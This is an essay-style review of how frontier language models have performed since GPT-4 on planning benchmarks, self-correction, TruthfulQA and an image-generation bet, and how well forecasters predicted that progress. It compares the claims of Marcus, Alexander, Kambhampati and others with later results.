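In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. They generated 360 new tasks so that the models couldn't have seen them in training, gave the models no tools, and checked every plan with VAL, the sound plan checker used in the GPT-4 experiments. They also ran Scorpion Maidu, a specialised planning program that had won a recent international competition.

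| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Kambhampati had proposed renaming as a way to detect retrieval. After the names changed, GPT-4.1 solved no tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer than before. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzle types despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But it lost seven tasks in each group, the types it recognised and the types it didn't, so recognition can't explain much of its success.

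GPT-5 produced a valid plan with 1,729 steps. If it had made one unrepaired error in every 1,000 steps, LeCun's formula would give it an 18% chance of completing a plan that long correctly. But these scores measure how well models produce plans. VAL checked the plans afterwards, so the results don't show whether the models could have told the valid ones from the invalid ones themselves.

More recent PlanBench scores vary widely. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash solved 97–99% of problems in four sections of the benchmark without help, while GPT-5.4 solved 7–49%. When GPT-5.4 could use several agents and an external planning program, it solved 90–100%. Its low scores without help are doubtful, because GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 76.6% under the same condition. GPT-5.4 may have reasoned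 too briefly, or the grader, a language model that compared each plan with a reference answer, may have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference.

### What changed after GPT-4

Developers made several changes at once. They used reinforcement learning to reward successful reasoning, let models write much longer chains of thought, connected them to tools, and divided work among several agents. Corrêa and colleagues tested single models without tools, so tools and multiple agents can't explain the planning results. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the most likely causes, though the newer models also differ from GPT-4 in size and training data.

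Valmeekam and colleagues described earlier language models as "approximate retrievers" and o1 as an approximate reasoner, "fundamentally different in nature". *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) also calls o1's architecture new and unknown, and recommends pairing such models, which it treats as better but still fallible generators, with a sound checker. If o1 doesn't count as a language model, its success doesn't refute the claim that language models can't plan. But the claim then applies only to models trained and used as GPT-4 was.

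OpenAI hasn't published o1's design, so we can't tell from o1 whether success required a new architecture. DeepSeek-R1 is better evidence because its parameters are public. It is a Transformer that DeepSeek trained from the same base model as its ordinary chat model, V3. R1 solved 157 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks with ordinary names and 93 with random ones. This refutes the claim that no Transformer can solve such problems without outside help.

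The claim is still defensible if it covers only Transformers that answer immediately, and the theorems about single passes give it some support. But users can let a Transformer write as many tokens as their computing budget allows. R1's success is also evidence only about planning. The closest equivalent for self-checking is DeepSeekMath-V2, whose verdicts on its own contest proofs mostly matched those of experts.

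Tools help only if the model acts on their results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes models that could use a program to test whether the web links in their answers worked. In final answers, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. GPT-5-nano ran the check but kept proposing links that had already failed it, in some cases for 14 rounds.

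Later models whose design is public, such as R1, still sample one token at a time and feed it back as input, and their training still starts with predicting text. Later systems also still give wrong answers with confidence, as Aletheia did on most of the Erdős problems it answered.

### Common sense and popular falsehoods

The record for Marcus and Davis's commonsense tests is less complete. When Davis and Marcus reran their examples in June 2022, the newer GPT-3 succeeded on 40 of 80, or 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. One of the new failures was a question about six frogs on a log, where two leave and then three more join. The 2020 model correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five.

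After GPT-4 came out, a user gave it the questions from Alexander's post and reported the result under the title *gpt 4 solves gary marcus induced flubs*. Like Alexander's retest, this one could miss tasks on which the newer model had become worse. A commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on these well-known questions. Another replied that GPT-4 did just as well on a couple of reworded ones, which is weak evidence against pure memorisation.

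On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat popular falsehoods, larger early models did worse than smaller ones. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) cites the original finding that GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than GPT-Neo, with 125 million. Someone extrapolating from this result could have expected even larger models to be even less truthful.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared the scores of 63 pretrained models from 16 families. Among the eight models in the Pythia family, truthfulness fell as scores on a test of everyday reasoning rose, with a correlation of −0.989. In larger models from other families, the two rose together. The change from falling to rising truthfulness came at 0.12 billion parameters in one family and 7 billion in another. Amin found no fall at any size in the Phi and Qwen3 families, whose developers had selected the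 training data more carefully.

The original result was therefore correct for the models tested but a poor predictor of how larger ones would behave. The selected data may explain why some families avoided the fall, though those families differ in other ways too, and recent models may have trained on TruthfulQA itself. Larger models also seem easier to correct. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the number of training examples needed to correct a model's truthfulness was roughly inversely proportional to its size, so a model ten times as large needed about a tenth as many.

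### Reviewing an answer, three years later

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that no model became more accurate by reviewing its own answers without outside help, and accuracy often fell. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues repeated the answer, critique and revision prompts with five newer models on two hard sets of questions, BBEH, which tests reasoning, and Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. They also tested the models on SAT problems, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. For these problems, they asked for a revised answer without a separate critique.

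Accuracy rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, and 14 of the rises were statistically significant. Both falls were on multiple-choice questions, and neither exceeded 1.25 points. The next table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and for Google's Gemini Pro (version 2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam and version 3 elsewhere). "Kept" is the share of right answers that stayed right, and "fixed" is the share of wrong answers that became right, both calculated from the published counts.

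| Test | Haiku accuracy | Kept | Fixed | Gemini accuracy | Kept | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% → 93.6% | 100% | 74% | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BBEH, open answers | 28.8% → 31.9% | 76% | 14% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 99.5% | 9% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 62% | 20% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 97% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0% → 13.5% | 23% | 12% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 73% | 16% |

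Gemini shows the clearest change from GPT-4. On the open BBEH questions it kept nearly all its right answers, though it fixed only one wrong answer in eleven. On Humanity's Last Exam it lost more than a quarter of its right answers, and its accuracy rose only because it had so many wrong answers to fix. (Some of the right answers it lost may have been lucky guesses.)

Reviews helped most on SAT, where a model can check each part of the formula in turn. Mistral Large, another of the five models, rose from 34.6% to 65.0%. If it had identified every wrong answer and retried those problems with the same 34.6% success rate, it would have reached only 57%. Its revisions must therefore have been better than fresh attempts, perhaps because a nearly correct solution is easy to repair. Stav and colleagues didn't compare reviews with majority voting or repeated sampling, so we don't know whether a review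 is the best use of the extra computation.

The choice of prompt still matters. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* used about 100 questions each from GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, two of the sets from the 2023 experiments, and averaged the results over models ranging from GPT-3.5 to newer reasoning models:

| Method | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| Single answer with a chain of thought | 92.0% | 78.0% |
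| RCI, which asks for a critique and an improved answer | 87.0% | 76.3% |
| Self-Refine | 91.7% | 81.1% |
| Reflexion without tools | 67.6% | 63.9% |

Self-Refine raised accuracy on GSM8K, but simply asking for a chain of thought did slightly better. Reflexion without tools lowered accuracy on GSM8K by almost 19 points, a far larger drop than reviewing answers had caused for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in Huang and colleagues' tests. The benchmark also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prompts that made it write and answer its own checking questions. On three harder sets, it corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right ones to wrong. At those rates, the method would raise accuracy for any model that starts below about 84%.

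Models that answer without long reasoning still often make their answers worse when they review them. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested five of them on materials science and found that self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had reported a problem that didn't exist, as GPT-3.5 did with the yogurts. The losses were largest on easy questions, where the models had the most right answers to begin with.

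Reasoning models can also be poor judges of their own mistakes. In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, correctly judged its own flawed reasoning 17.3% of the time and another model's 44.1% of the time. When tested on its own reasoning, it failed outright in 67.7% of cases and ran out of thinking space in the remaining 15%. QwQ's own errors may have come from harder riddles, so this comparison has the same problem as An and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with weaker models.

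*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three ordinary chat models on school maths problems. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than the strongest one, whose errors were deeper. The strongest model initially answered 94% of a set of 500 problems correctly, which leaves only about 30 errors to study. Errors that researchers insert into a model's reasoning are easier to correct, and *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without special reasoning training could recover from them.

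The accuracy of the strongest reasoning model in these tests no longer fell after a review. It usually rose, but only slightly on tasks without explicit conditions to check. This could mean that, before answering, reasoning models already catch most of the errors they can find, or that they have only learned not to change their answers. Gemini's perfect record on SAT supports the first explanation for that task, though it had only a few wrong answers to fix.

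### The image bet

In June 2022 Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to follow complicated descriptions within three years. Vitor thought the generators failed at this because they lacked an internal model of the world. Under the terms given in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025), the best model available would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail.

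| Date | Prompts drawn correctly | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | 1 of 5 | Professional data labellers |
| January 2024 | 2 of 5 | The same company's team |
| December 2024 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed that he had won |

Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, believing that three prompts had succeeded, and had to withdraw the claim. He later won the bet, but progress was much slower than he had expected when he first wrote that such problems might disappear after a few months of research.

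In his reply, *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that the models had mastered the skill. Companies can train a model on any prompt that has been public for years, or on many variations of it. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. It also misread its own pictures when he asked it to diagnose the errors. Alexander tried a harder prompt himself, and that attempt failed too.

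Marcus is right that five published prompts can't establish a general skill. But targeted training on published examples can't explain all the progress described in this section, because Corrêa and colleagues generated new planning tasks and scrambled the names in them. Training on many similar problems isn't cheating if the model can then solve new ones. A user who wants an answer checked cares whether the check works on that answer, however the model learned to do it.

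Marcus also objected that the kinds of failure persist even after individual examples are fixed. In *Image generation* (2025), he reported that Google's Imagen 4 failed all four times when he asked for a horse riding an astronaut, an example he had used since 2022. By April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 had produced a picture of a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle (Willison, 2026). One picture can't establish a success rate, but the prompt was more complicated than the one Imagen had failed on.

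The failures Marcus finds are real, but finding them takes increasingly complicated requests. In his reply to Alexander, he predicted that people would have no trouble finding clear failures even in late 2027, because of limits built into language models. Finding such failures then would confirm the prediction but not his explanation for it.

### What Marcus and Alexander predicted

Shortly before GPT-4's release, Marcus made seven predictions in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, published in Communications of the ACM. He expected GPT-4 to solve many individual questions from earlier tests but still fail in longer and more complex situations. He also expected it to invent facts often and remain unreliable at reasoning. These predictions were largely right, as GPT-4's results on planning and self-correction show.

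His last prediction was that within a decade the field would move from scaling language models to combining them with other techniques, including explicit tools for reasoning and planning. Systems that write proofs for Lean fit this description well. But he also thought that trustworthy AI would need "genuinely new architectures" with explicit world models at their core. DeepSeek-R1's results count against this for planning, although the model fails more than half of its tasks and so is hardly trustworthy.

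One of Alexander's five predictions from 2022 seems to have come true already. He gave a 97% chance that Marcus would admit before 2030 that a new language model was significantly better than the best of 2022. After GPT-4 came out, Marcus wrote in Communications of the ACM that the model was "clearly better than GPT-3 and 3.5", though only in quantity, not quality. The other four predictions remain open, including that models would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. Marcus reported that GPT-5 still struggled to follow the rules of chess.

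### Forecasting from a low score

In his reply to Alexander, Marcus also mentioned that models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

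A score can rise this quickly without any sudden breakthrough. Suppose a model scores 3% and its successors' odds of solving a puzzle double every two months. The score would be 11% after four months, 33% after eight, 66% after a year and 96% after 19 months. Someone who sees only the 3% can't tell whether models are at the start of such a curve or have reached a limit. ARC-AGI-2 was chosen as an example because its score rose, so it shows that a low score can mislead but can't show how often that happens.

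Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had forecast in August 2025 that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

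Forecasts were furthest off on open mathematical problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, with Claude in November 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had expected it, and Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

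Forecasts for shorter periods were much better. Epoch AI's *how well did forecasters predict 2025 ai progress* compares the median answers to a survey with the scores at the end of 2025:

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

Many of Todd's examples are benchmarks that companies were trying to improve on, which may have made the forecasts look worse than they would on ordinary work. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by late 2026. None of these forecasts covered the share of their own wrong answers that models would accept when checking their work.
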